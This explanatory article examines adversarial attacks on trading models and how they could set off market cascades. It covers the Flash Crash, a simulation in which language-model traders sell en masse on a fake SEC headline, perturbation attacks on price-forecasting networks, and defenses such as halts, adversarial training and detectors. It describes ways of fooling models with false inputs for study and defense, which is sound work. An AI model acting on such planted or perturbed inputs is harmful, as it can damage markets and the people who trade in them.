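Suppose the best bid for a stock is $10.00, and the book holds buy orders for 1,000 shares at that price and at every cent below it. If a perturbation makes one program predict a fall and sell 200 shares, the best bid stays at $10.00. If 100 programs are fooled and each immediately sells 200 shares, the 20,000 shares use up 20 price levels, assuming nobody replenishes them. The last shares sell at $9.81, and the best bid falls 2 percent to $9.80.

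If buyers add 800 new shares for every 1,000 sold, the price falls by only four cents. The faster the programs sell, the less time buyers have to add those shares.

The fall becomes a chain reaction if it makes other programs sell too. Let k be the number of extra shares they sell for each one-cent fall. The first 20 cents bring 20k more shares, which use up another 20k/1,000 levels and bring more selling in turn. If k is below 1,000, the total number of levels used up is

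20 / (1 − k/1,000)

The price falls by 40 cents when k = 500 and by two dollars when k = 900. When k is 1,000 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the price keeps falling until buyers return or trading stops.

The perturbation directly causes only the first 20,000 shares of selling. Later sellers are reacting to a real fall in price, so their models need not be vulnerable to the perturbation. The bound on the perturbation's norm therefore does not limit how far the price can fall.

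### The Flash Crash and the false tweet

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 9 percent in a 36-minute crash, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). The official report by the CFTC and the SEC traces the fall to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rose as fast traders passed contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster.

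*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes how Kirilenko and colleagues studied the crash using records that identify market participants. They reported in 2017 that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) concludes that high-frequency trading did not start the crash but contributed to it through "hot potato" volume.

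The official report also found that the sudden price change triggered most participants' automatic risk limits and halted their trading, while some high-frequency firms continued. A program that stops trading no longer replenishes the book, though it does not push the price down itself. In the worked case, a book with 500 shares per level instead of 1,000 would lose 40 levels to the same 20,000 shares. A chain can therefore grow because buyers leave, even if no other program starts selling.

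The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices then stabilized and began to recover. Pauses on other exchanges worked less well. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) identifies poor coordination among exchanges as a cause of the crash, because fast traders could keep trading on any exchange that had not paused.

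*Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with slow and fast traders. The price sometimes fell by at least 5 percent and recovered within half an hour. These crashes disappeared when the market contained only slow traders.

In the second event, on 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). One false input reached many traders, and enough of them sold to move the whole market. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from programs that read the tweet, people who read it, or programs that reacted to falling prices.

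The 2010 sell program placed genuine orders, and the tweet was a false statement that anyone could read, so neither event began with a norm-bounded perturbation. Both are evidence about what happens after many traders act in the same direction, but not about whether a small change in price data could make them do so.

### A fake headline and 400 language-model traders

In September 2026, the same two researchers published the most detailed simulation of such a chain so far, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). They first measured how three language models trade, giving each one recent prices, a position of 300 shares and, in some cases, an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. With the headline, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash sold in every case. When the models sold, they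 nearly always sold the whole position.

The researchers then placed up to 800 traders with these measured habits in a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. The simulation covers one hour in steps of one second. At each step,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when prices become volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each language-model trader decides once every 240 seconds, the time a popular trading agent took to reach a decision. It sells its 300 shares in one order.

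The fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent in a market without language-model traders. With DeepSeek traders, it caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in 2 percent of runs with 100 traders and 92 percent of runs with 200. With 400 traders, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the traders used. The deepest fall in each run averaged about 9.6 percent.

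The rate of selling explains most of that fall. Each trader sees the headline with probability 14/15, so 400 DeepSeek traders sell about 112,000 shares in 240 seconds, or 467 per second. The value traders buy that many only when the price is 467/80, or $5.83, below its true value. The rest of the fall comes from orders arriving close together and from the rising price impact. The same calculation predicts a fall of $9.17 when someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the simulation produced 9.2 percent.

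The crash after the headline is therefore mainly a shared error, not a chain reaction. Luna never traded on price changes alone, yet 400 Luna traders caused as deep a fall as 400 DeepSeek traders. Two other shocks, in which an outside seller pushes the price down, test the reaction to falling prices. The table gives the average deepest fall in percent:

| Shock | No language-model traders | 400 Luna | 400 Gemini | 400 DeepSeek |
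|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Outside sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls if its position was already losing money, which nearly doubled the size of the largest crash, while Luna added nothing to it. How strongly a population of models amplifies a fall therefore depends on how those models react to price, and a model can be easy to fool with a headline without being prone to sell after a large fall.

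Timing also affects whether the market crashes. When the researchers gave each trader its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 DeepSeek traders crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97 percent. When each trader split its sale into four orders, no run crashed with 200 traders, but every run crashed with 400 or more. In deeper markets, it took proportionally more traders to cause a crash.

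Traders that behave alike can sometimes stabilize a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to its fair value, because the models detected when it was too high or too low and traded to correct it. Those models had an accurate view of the stock's value, and traders who shared a false view would probably push the price toward the wrong value just as efficiently.

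### Trading halts and loss limits

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the band extends 5 percent on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. The headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 traders, because the orders arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. For example, if a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so trading continues.

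Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that run in ordinary code, outside the language model. An automatic halt freezes a trader's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, defined as more than three standard deviations of price moves in a calm market. Hard loss limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop a trader once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. With 400 DeepSeek traders, the average deepest falls in percent were:

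| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Both | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

With hard limits alone, 6 percent of headline runs still had a crash, because traders sold on the headline before any of them had lost money. A drawback of the automatic halt is that it also stops trading when there is no shock. In an hour without one, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek traders and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini traders.

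A loss limit needs to stop the trader from trading rather than sell its shares. When the researchers replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss order, which sells a position once the price has fallen by 3 percent, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed the price past other traders' limits. In the earlier formula, stop-loss orders raised k above the number of shares that each level could absorb.

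The simulation probably overstates the benefit of halts because its value traders never leave the market. However far the price falls, they keep buying 80 shares per second for every dollar of the fall. In 2010, automatic limits also stopped firms that would otherwise have been buying. Halting sellers helps, but the experiment did not test halting buyers at the same time, which could deepen a crash.

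### What carries over to convolutional and LSTM traders

The relation between the speed of selling and the depth of the fall does not depend on why a program sells. The two controls act only on prices, positions and orders, so they would work the same way for an LSTM. Many firms that use such models must already have similar controls. Wang and Saxena point out that an SEC rule requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

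The selling probabilities measured in language models shown fake headlines do not apply to neural networks that trade on price data. A fake headline changes the meaning of the information, so a language model that treats it as true has a sensible reason to sell. To produce a similar effect in price-based networks, an attacker would need a perturbation that stays within its norm bound, survives each firm's data preparation and pushes many different models the same way. The effect could also end quickly, because new prices replace the altered ones in the model's input.

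Speed is another difference. Suppose a perturbation fools 40 percent of 400 price-reading programs, and each of those 160 sells 300 shares. Over four minutes, the 48,000 shares would lower the price in this market by about $2.50, which is not a flash crash. If the programs sold within ten seconds, the value traders would have little time to respond. Ignoring noise and changes in λ, the fall would be

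(4,800 / 80) × (1 − e^(−0.0004 × 80 × 10)) ≈ $16

Faster models can therefore do more damage even if the attack fools fewer of them. But the simulation leaves out professional market makers, who also respond within milliseconds in a real market. The $16 figure illustrates the importance of speed but is not an estimate of how large a crash would be.

Backtests on recorded prices cannot show whether one fooled model can set off a chain of bad trades. In their October 2026 study of false news, Wang and Saxena found that one fake item led a language-model trader to put about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power into a trade. If 1,000 traders did the same, they would trade about $16 million, but a backtest would fill every order at the same recorded price. Wang and Saxena say that the number of traders needed to push a thin order book into a cascade depends on the traders' own price impact, which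 their single-book backtest does not model. The experiments on recorded data by Goldblum and by Nehemya and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Learned order-book simulators

A newer kind of simulator could in principle supply the missing reaction. It is a neural network trained on past order messages that generates the next order from the current state of the book, so its output changes when an outside trader adds an order. But Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) found in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* that a simulator can be realistic when it runs by itself (realism in isolation) but not when somebody trades against it (interactive realism).

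Their simulator produced realistic prices when run alone, but simple strategies could exploit it. In one, a trader kept a buy order for 200 shares one tick behind the best bid and a sell order for 20 shares on the other side. The network relied too heavily on the imbalance between buy and sell orders, so it raised the price. The trader bought shares as it rose and sold them at the end for a profit. A trading program trained by reinforcement learning learned a version of the same strategy. Adding more market variables to the network's input made the attack less profitable but did not eliminate it.

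Using a neural network to simulate the market creates a serious problem for simulating a cascade. An adversary's orders might cause a crash by fooling the simulator's network rather than the trading models being tested.

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, measured the reaction of five newer generators on five Nasdaq stocks. They split a large order into 100 small ones, fed these to each generator and compared the price response with a well-established pattern in real markets:

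I = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β

I is the price change, σ the daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the daily trading volume. In real markets, Y and the exponent β are both about 0.5, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The generators had exponents between 0.63 and 1.21. At 0.9, such an order moves the price about 3.5 times as far.

The response was also too strong. For the chipmaker AMD, the estimates of Y were four to seventeen times the real value. After a large order ends, a real price typically reverses a third of its move within one or two times the order's duration, but none of the generators showed a credible recovery. To check that the generators were reacting to the orders, the researchers hid the orders from them in a second set of runs, and the price moved much less in all 25 combinations of model and stock.

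Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that today's generators "remain unsuitable as environments for execution agents". The generators' errors would tend to exaggerate a cascade. Suppose that in a real market, selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by one cent and causes trading programs to sell 300 more. Each round of selling is smaller than the last, so the chain soon ends. In a simulator that moves the price four times as far, the same programs would sell 1,200 more, and each round would be larger than the last. A crash in one of these simulators would therefore be weak evidence of danger. It would be more informative if prices stayed stable despite the exaggerated reaction, although a generator could still miss other dangers, such as buyers leaving.

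### Official assessments

In 2026, the Bank of England gave several conditional warnings about correlated trading. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee named collusion and threats to liquidity as further possible harms (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what could happen if many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

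US politicians have raised the same concern. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including some about correlated decisions and herding, as Wang and Saxena note.

These assessments concern agents that respond alike to the same information, whether or not anyone has altered it. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* that the Bank of England is still studying, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, how likely AI agents are to herd in this way and whether regulators should require circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

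## Training models on perturbed data

Trading halts and loss limits act after a model has made its forecast. Adversarial training tries to make the forecast itself harder to change by training the model on perturbed examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one optimization inside another:

minimize over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

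The inner part of adversarial training is an attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation δ that causes the highest loss on each training example. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so the attack has to run again at every training step.

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, trained a network on 128 general time-series datasets, using a 40-step attack to perturb the data during training. This took 22 times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under attack rose from 43.7 to 53.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered data fell from 82.3 to 80.7 percent.

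Han also tried a defense that averages six models, five of which add noise to their input, blank out parts of it or smooth it. It did slightly better under the same attack (55.9 percent) and took less than a third of the training time. But random changes to the input also disrupt the gradients that an attack follows, and Han used only gradient-based attacks, so part of this robustness may be gradient masking.

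Adversarial training can be used to help a model forecast correctly after somebody has altered its input, or to help it generalize to new data. Prices are noisy, and a model that fits the exact values in its training data may do badly on new days. Small perturbations during training can stop it from relying on those values. Security and generalization need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. To test security, researchers have to attack the finished model with perturbations computed for that model. To test generalization, they measure its accuracy on later, unaltered data.

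### Why weak signals do not survive

In a simple linear model, accuracy on clean data can conflict with robustness to perturbed data. Let the label y be +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and let each input equal yμ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where μ is the input's mean signal. An attacker who can shift every input by ε against the label reduces the mean signal to μ − ε. If an input's μ is smaller than ε, its average after the attack has the opposite sign to the label, and the best defense is to give it a weight of zero.

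Suppose one input has a signal of 0.10, a hundred others have a signal of 0.03 each, and ε is 0.05. With independent, normally distributed noise and the best possible weights for each kind of training, the accuracies are:

| Training | Inputs used | Unaltered data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All 101 | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial | Only the strong one | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The ordinary model gets most of its accuracy from adding up the hundred weak inputs, and the attack reverses the signal in every one of them. An adversarially trained model avoids this by ignoring those inputs, but its accuracy on unaltered data is more than eight points lower. The result depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.02, every input keeps some of its signal under attack, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered data by less than one point.

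Images often contain signals strong enough to survive a small perturbation ε. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarially trained networks kept more than 89 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under strong attacks, but only a little over 45 percent on small color photographs. Short-term price forecasts probably lose more accuracy, since they tend to combine many weak signals. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in language models, where models that are less sensitive to input changes also miss fine distinctions.

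### Perturbing features inside an LSTM

In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) aimed to improve generalization. They describe the paper, published in 2019, as the first to explore adversarial training for time series.

Their model is an attentive LSTM. It reads 11 numbers per day, such as the opening price relative to the close and several moving averages. The LSTM produces a state for each day, and an attention layer computes a weighted average of these states, with weights that depend on the input. This average and the last day's state together form a list of features e. The output is

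ŷ = w · e + b

and its sign is the forecast, positive for a rise and negative for a fall. The loss for one example is max(0, 1 − yŷ), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

Feng and colleagues perturb the features e rather than the prices because computing gradients back through every step of the LSTM is slow, and because perturbations on different days might interact in ways they could not control. The perturbation has Euclidean length ε and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training minimizes the loss on the original features plus β times the loss on the perturbed ones.

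Because the last layer is linear, this perturbation has a simple form. Whenever the loss is above zero, its gradient with respect to e is −yw, so the perturbation is −εyw/‖w‖ and the second loss becomes

max(0, 1 + ε‖w‖ − yŷ)

Each perturbed example lowers the model's confidence by the same amount, ε‖w‖. The adversarial term therefore trains the model to keep a wider margin around the decision boundary. The method never searches for a price pattern that fools the LSTM.

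The researchers tested the model on two sets of US stocks and left out days with small price moves, between about −0.5 and +0.5 percent. Test accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | 88 stocks, last quarter of 2015 | 50 stocks, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90 | 51.94 |
| With random perturbations | 55.08 | 52.43 |
| With adversarial perturbations | 57.20 | 53.05 |

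Adversarial training gained 2.3 points on the first dataset and 1.1 on the second. Feng and colleagues also tested random perturbations, but they added these to the model's input and the adversarial ones to its internal features, so some of the difference in results may come from where the perturbation was added.

Feng and colleagues also report that, under attack, the ordinary model's relative loss of accuracy was 4.3 times that of the adversarially trained model. But this attack also perturbed the internal features. Suppose the earlier layers responded twice as strongly to prices and the weights w were half as large. The forecast for every price series would stay the same, so false prices would do as much damage as before. Yet a feature perturbation of length ε would move the output only half as far, and the model would look more robust. (LSTM states lie between −1 and 1, which limits this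 rescaling.) A bound on e therefore does not correspond to a fixed price change in cents.

The higher test accuracy was measured on unaltered inputs, so it is not evidence that the model resists altered ones. In the linear example, the model with the higher accuracy on unaltered data does worse under attack. Goldblum's multilayer network showed the same pattern when compared with the linear model.

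### Retraining on one known perturbation

Nehemya and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defense. They added the fixed perturbation from their attack on one-minute prices to part of the retraining data and kept the original labels. When perturbed examples made up 40 percent of the data, the targeted fooling rate fell from more than 90 percent to about 70 percent, but directional accuracy on unaltered prices also fell, from almost 70 percent to a little under 60 percent. They conclude that making the model more robust in this way is "unsuitable for this domain".

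Judging by fooling rate and accuracy, retraining protected the model no better than replacing a random half of its forecasts with coin flips would have. Half of the test examples are rises, so random guessing would give a fooling rate and an accuracy of 50 percent each. Replacing half of the original model's forecasts with random guesses would therefore lower its fooling rate from about 93 percent to about 71 percent and its accuracy from about 67 percent to about 58 percent, almost exactly the retrained model's figures.

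The trial by Nehemya and colleagues gives little evidence about the benefits or drawbacks of full adversarial training, so it doesn't show that the method is unsuitable for trading. They trained on one perturbation that the defender already knew, whereas the min-max method computes new ones as the model changes. They also reused the old perturbation in their test. An attacker who computed a new one for the retrained model would probably fool it more than 70 percent of the time, so the trial may overstate the protection.

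Accuracy probably falls so much because this perturbation imitates the price slope that the models likely depend on. Learning to ignore one known perturbation should otherwise reduce accuracy only a little. In the idealized model used earlier for this attack, the average slope before a rise is about 0.011 percent per minute, only a quarter of what the attacker can add. A model that stops reacting to the perturbation therefore also loses most of its ability to forecast.

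If this explanation is right, the conclusion may well hold for these models and labels, but not necessarily for a model with stronger signals or for a smaller ε. Retraining did not reduce the accuracy of the candlestick network described earlier, though it gave little protection. A better test for trading models would recompute the perturbations throughout training, run new attacks on the finished model, and repeat this for several values of ε.

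### Random shocks, adverse markets and critics

Several studies from September and October 2026 train financial models on altered data, but mostly to prepare them for changing markets. Abolghasemi and colleagues add random shocks to order-book data in StochLOB, their forecasting model. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) and *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) train trading programs against an adversary that makes the market less favorable. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary to make a market simulator more realistic.

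| Study | What varies in training | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Random noise on order-flow inputs, with no adversary | Later real data, including the most turbulent periods |
| Schneider and colleagues | Probabilities and shapes of price paths, within two budgets | Changed market conditions |
| Yang and Xu | Six market parameters | Changed market conditions |
| Bismuth and colleagues | Orders from the simulator, which a critic compares with real ones | Realism on later data |

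None of these main tests uses a norm-bounded attack on a model's inputs. The trials by Nehemya and colleagues and by Han do, though Han's data are not specifically financial.

During training, StochLOB's classifier learns from the original data window, while a noisy copy passes through the same internal layers to a second output. This output learns the direction from the noisy copy back toward the original data. The noise is heavy-tailed, so very large shocks occur far more often than under a normal distribution, as they do in real order flow. The developers remove the second output after training, so it doesn't slow down forecasts.

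On Bitcoin data from July 2026, the new method was 68.9 percent accurate at a horizon of 100 seconds, compared with 68.3 percent for the best conventional model. At 1,000 seconds, a linear model had the best F1 score. Abolghasemi and colleagues also compared heavy-tailed noise with normal noise on the most turbulent tenth of the test windows, using three measures of turbulence and four horizons. Heavy-tailed noise did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.07 in macro-F1. However, each comparison uses the better of two heavy-tailed models against a single model with normal noise, which favors the new method, and the test data cover less than four days.

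A model that withstands random noise may still be vulnerable to an attack, because random noise rarely shifts the data in the most harmful direction. Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their method, since their noise is spread equally across all directions while real market shocks concentrate in a few.

A bank that sells an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying stock, and in deep hedging a neural network decides how much to hold at each step. Schneider and colleagues train the network against an adversary that gives more weight to price paths used in training on which the network loses heavily, and also shifts the paths in the direction that increases the loss. The reweighting and the shifts have separate limits. The limit on shifts applies to their average size, so the adversary can move a sensitive path further than the rest.

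In simulated markets that drifted away from the training conditions, shifting and reweighting the paths reduced the average loss in the worst cases by 19 percent, from 8.99 to 7.27. Shifting alone reduced it by 13 percent. The combined method slightly worsened the average result, from −4.53 to −4.57. Its gains were less consistent in simulations fitted to the real prices of five stocks, where it lowered the risk in six of ten comparisons and matched ordinary training in three. He, Sutter and Gonon, who developed the path-shifting method that Schneider and colleagues extend, found in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) that the gains were largest when training data were scarce.

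The training shifts prices within a norm-based budget and calculates profits and losses on the shifted path, as if those prices were real. It therefore does not prepare a model for a falsified feed, where the model would see one set of prices and trade at another.

In Yang and Xu's market-making simulation, an adversary sets the price trend, the number of incoming orders, how sensitive trades are to the quoted price, how strongly orders cluster, how quickly the clusters fade and how far each trade moves the price. These settings stay fixed for a whole episode. Yang and Xu compare market makers by their average profit in the worst 10 percent of runs.

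An earlier adversarial method, which controls three of the six parameters, beat training on randomly chosen markets in only 9 of 19 test markets. Yang and Xu's version beat the earlier method in all 19 and random training in 18, with the same number of training steps. It also added an LSTM, and no experiment isolates the LSTM's effect. In the standard market, which has no clustering or price impact, average profit rose from 19.8 under the earlier method to 27.0, which suggests that the LSTM made the program a better market maker in general. The program's only inputs are the time and its own inventory, so the experiments don't test the effect of false prices or misleading orders in the book.

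**Post-training a simulator.** Bismuth and colleagues start with a network, the generator, that produces order messages for Google stock. They train a second network, the critic, to tell generated sequences from real ones, and adjust the generator to make this harder. On data from January and February 2026, the average error across 21 market statistics fell by 17.6 percent. The accuracy of the generator's price-direction forecasts did not change measurably. Each post-training run took 12 GPU-hours, compared with 170 for the original training.

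Training for too long undid the improvement. After about 15 to 20 steps, the generator began to exploit weaknesses in the critic, and by step 50 one of three test runs was 25 percent less realistic than before post-training. Even in the selected versions, the error in the spread between the best bid and ask grew by 34 percent. Anyone using such a simulator to test orders near the best prices would have to check the spread separately.

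## Detecting altered inputs and bounding their effect

A trading firm can also leave its model unchanged and try to detect altered inputs before the program acts on them. Zeng and colleagues surveyed attack studies on financial time series and transaction records and found no effective detection or defense in them.

### Detectors trained on a known attack

Nehemya and colleagues tested two detectors, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a neural network, on their fixed perturbation of one-minute prices. The nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training examples. The researchers trained both detectors on the exact perturbation used in the test, which a real defender would not have. They altered 10 percent of the inputs and measured recall (the share of altered inputs that were flagged) and precision (the share of flagged inputs that were altered). They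 plotted both measures without stating the values, but detection got worse over the test weeks.

A calculation shows how hard the task is even with full knowledge of the perturbation. The earlier example, which lowers the first two prices of a five-minute block and raises the last two, changes three of the one-minute price moves by 0.075 percent each. If genuine moves are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percent, the best possible detector separates altered from genuine inputs by

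√3 × 0.075 / 0.05 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations

With its threshold halfway between the two groups, the detector catches 90 percent of the altered inputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the genuine ones. If volatility doubles, these figures become 74 and 26 percent. Volatility probably rose in the last two test weeks, which may partly explain why the detectors got worse.

An attacker could compute a perturbation that neither detector had encountered, but repeating any fixed perturbation leaves a pattern. If the perturbation above repeats every five minutes, the reported price falls by an extra 0.15 percent at the start of each block. The average of twelve of these moves has a standard error of 0.014 percent, so even someone who had never seen the perturbation could detect the pattern from an hour of data. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to alter only a few forecasts or keep changing the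 perturbation.

Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to recognize the attacks on the slope of a forecast. Adversarial training was impractical in this case, because the forecasting model uses overlapping windows and every altered 100-day input would have needed its own data file. The detector's results were:

| Altered series | Accuracy | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint-slope attack | 52.1% | 27.8% | 0.04 |
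| Best-fit-slope attack | 56.3% | 26.4% | 0.13 |
| Artificially generated series | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.86 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Specificity is the share of negatives, usually the genuine series, that the detector classifies correctly. The kappa values are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of genuine and altered series, so the remaining figures can be calculated. For the endpoint attack, the detector flagged 76 percent of the altered series and 72 percent of the genuine ones. If Luszczynski instead counted the altered series as negatives, it flagged 28 percent of those and 24 percent of the genuine ones. Under either reading, the detector flagged altered series only 4 percentage points more often than genuine ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a series had been altered.

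Detection worked much better on the generated series because of a weakness in the generator. Luszczynski made 99-day series that raised the forecast by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial series and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The daily returns had nearly the same spread as real ones, 1.5 percent compared with 1.6 percent. But the prices all followed much the same course, a large initial rise and then a steep fall, which made the series easy to recognize.

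A detector also protects only the data that pass through it. Luszczynski points out that malware in the program's files could alter the data after the check. Comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files with the developer's would expose an outsider's changes. If a member of the development team made the changes, the fingerprints would match, and only a code review could reveal them.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

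Most inputs to a trading program are genuine, so most alarms from even a fairly good detector are false. The table shows the results for 100,000 inputs if a detector catches 80 percent of the altered inputs and wrongly flags 20 percent of the genuine ones.

| Share of inputs altered | Altered inputs flagged | Genuine inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 18,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% |
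| 0.1% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% |

If one input in a thousand is altered, a detector must wrongly flag no more than about one genuine input in 1,250 for half of its alarms to be correct. Testing a detector on data in which 10 percent or half of the inputs are altered therefore makes it look far more useful than it would be in practice.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A program that makes a forecast every minute would produce about 78 false alarms in a trading day, far too many for a person to investigate. Skipping every flagged forecast would block four fifths of the altered forecasts but also lose a fifth of the genuine ones. That might be acceptable during a suspected attack, but it would be a heavy loss under a permanent rule.

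Requiring several alarms in a row makes false alarms rarer. If the detector's errors were independent, five genuine inputs in a row would all trigger an alarm 0.03 percent of the time, and five altered ones 33 percent of the time. If one run in a thousand were altered, precision would be about 51 percent. But successive inputs share most of their data, so a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the next more likely.

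### Comparing data feeds

Nehemya and colleagues also consider comparing prices from several brokers. This can be much more sensitive than examining a single feed, because market moves appear in every feed and cancel out when one is subtracted from another. The average perturbation of 3.6 cents for a $141 stock is hard to notice in one feed but obvious if two unaltered feeds normally agree to within a cent. The feeds have to be synchronized, though a one-second delay in one of them would typically add only about 0.9 cents to the difference for this stock.

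When two feeds disagree, a trading firm can't tell from them alone which is false. Checking a third feed can settle the question if it comes from an independent source, but two brokers that buy their data from the same supplier could pass on the same false price.

Nehemya and colleagues note that comparing feeds adds expense and delay. The trader has to pay for the additional data, and the program has to wait for the slowest feed. A one-second wait matters little to a forecast of the next five minutes. In the London data used for DeepLOB, about five order-book events occur per second, so the same wait would take up a quarter of a 20-event forecast horizon. A fast program could trade first and compare the feeds afterwards, which would limit the effect of a falsified feed to a few trades.

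Comparing feeds cannot expose fake orders on the exchange, which appear in all of them.

### Learned detectors of order-book manipulation

Fake orders have to be recognized from the trading pattern, and Lin and Yang (2025) trained networks to do this in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*. They took Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from one day in January 2015 with no reported manipulation, and inserted artificial spoofing. In each episode, a trader places one order meant to trade, then 10 to 15 fake orders across five levels on the other side of the book. The fake orders total five to six times the size of an average order. The trader cancels all of them 100 to 500 milliseconds after the first order trades.

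One network compresses the order book into a short list of numbers. A second combines this list with 13 hand-built measures, such as the average size of recent cancellations, and learns to place manipulated examples close together and far from normal ones. A standard outlier detector then learns what normal trading looks like and flags trading that differs from it.

The best version had a recall of 95.2 percent and a precision of 40.2 percent, compared with 73.3 and 23.8 percent for the same network with conventional training. Manipulated orders made up 5 percent of the test data, so it must have flagged about 7.5 percent of the normal orders. In the training data, only 0.03 percent of orders were manipulated. At that rate, precision would be about 0.4 percent, as in the last row of the table above.

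Five of the six networks tested were worse at detecting spoofing spread over five levels than spoofing at one level. With the new training method, adding the raw order book to the best network's inputs lowered its average precision over all thresholds from 0.51 to 0.47, while adding the compressed version raised it to 0.68.

The training and test data contain the same kind of artificial spoofing, so the results may not carry over to other patterns. The rule for starting an episode may also have made detection easier. As printed, it requires the best bid to be 0.08 percent above the best ask, which is impossible in a valid book. If Lin and Yang meant the reverse, every episode starts when the spread is wide, and the detector may have partly learned to recognize wide spreads. They did not test orders computed from a model's gradient or one-share orders at empty prices, which are far smaller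 than the bursts this detector was trained to find.

### Abstaining from uncertain forecasts

A program can also ignore forecasts in which its model has little confidence, whatever the cause. Linna, Iosifidis and colleagues (2025), in *LOBERT*, tested this on four Nasdaq stocks with a network that reads individual order messages as well as snapshots of the book. Their program acts only if the most likely class has at least a set probability. For forecasts of the next 100 messages, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) changed as follows:

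| Minimum probability | LOBERT: F1 | LOBERT: forecasts kept | DeepLOB: F1 | DeepLOB: forecasts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.55 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 10% | 0.61 | 28% |

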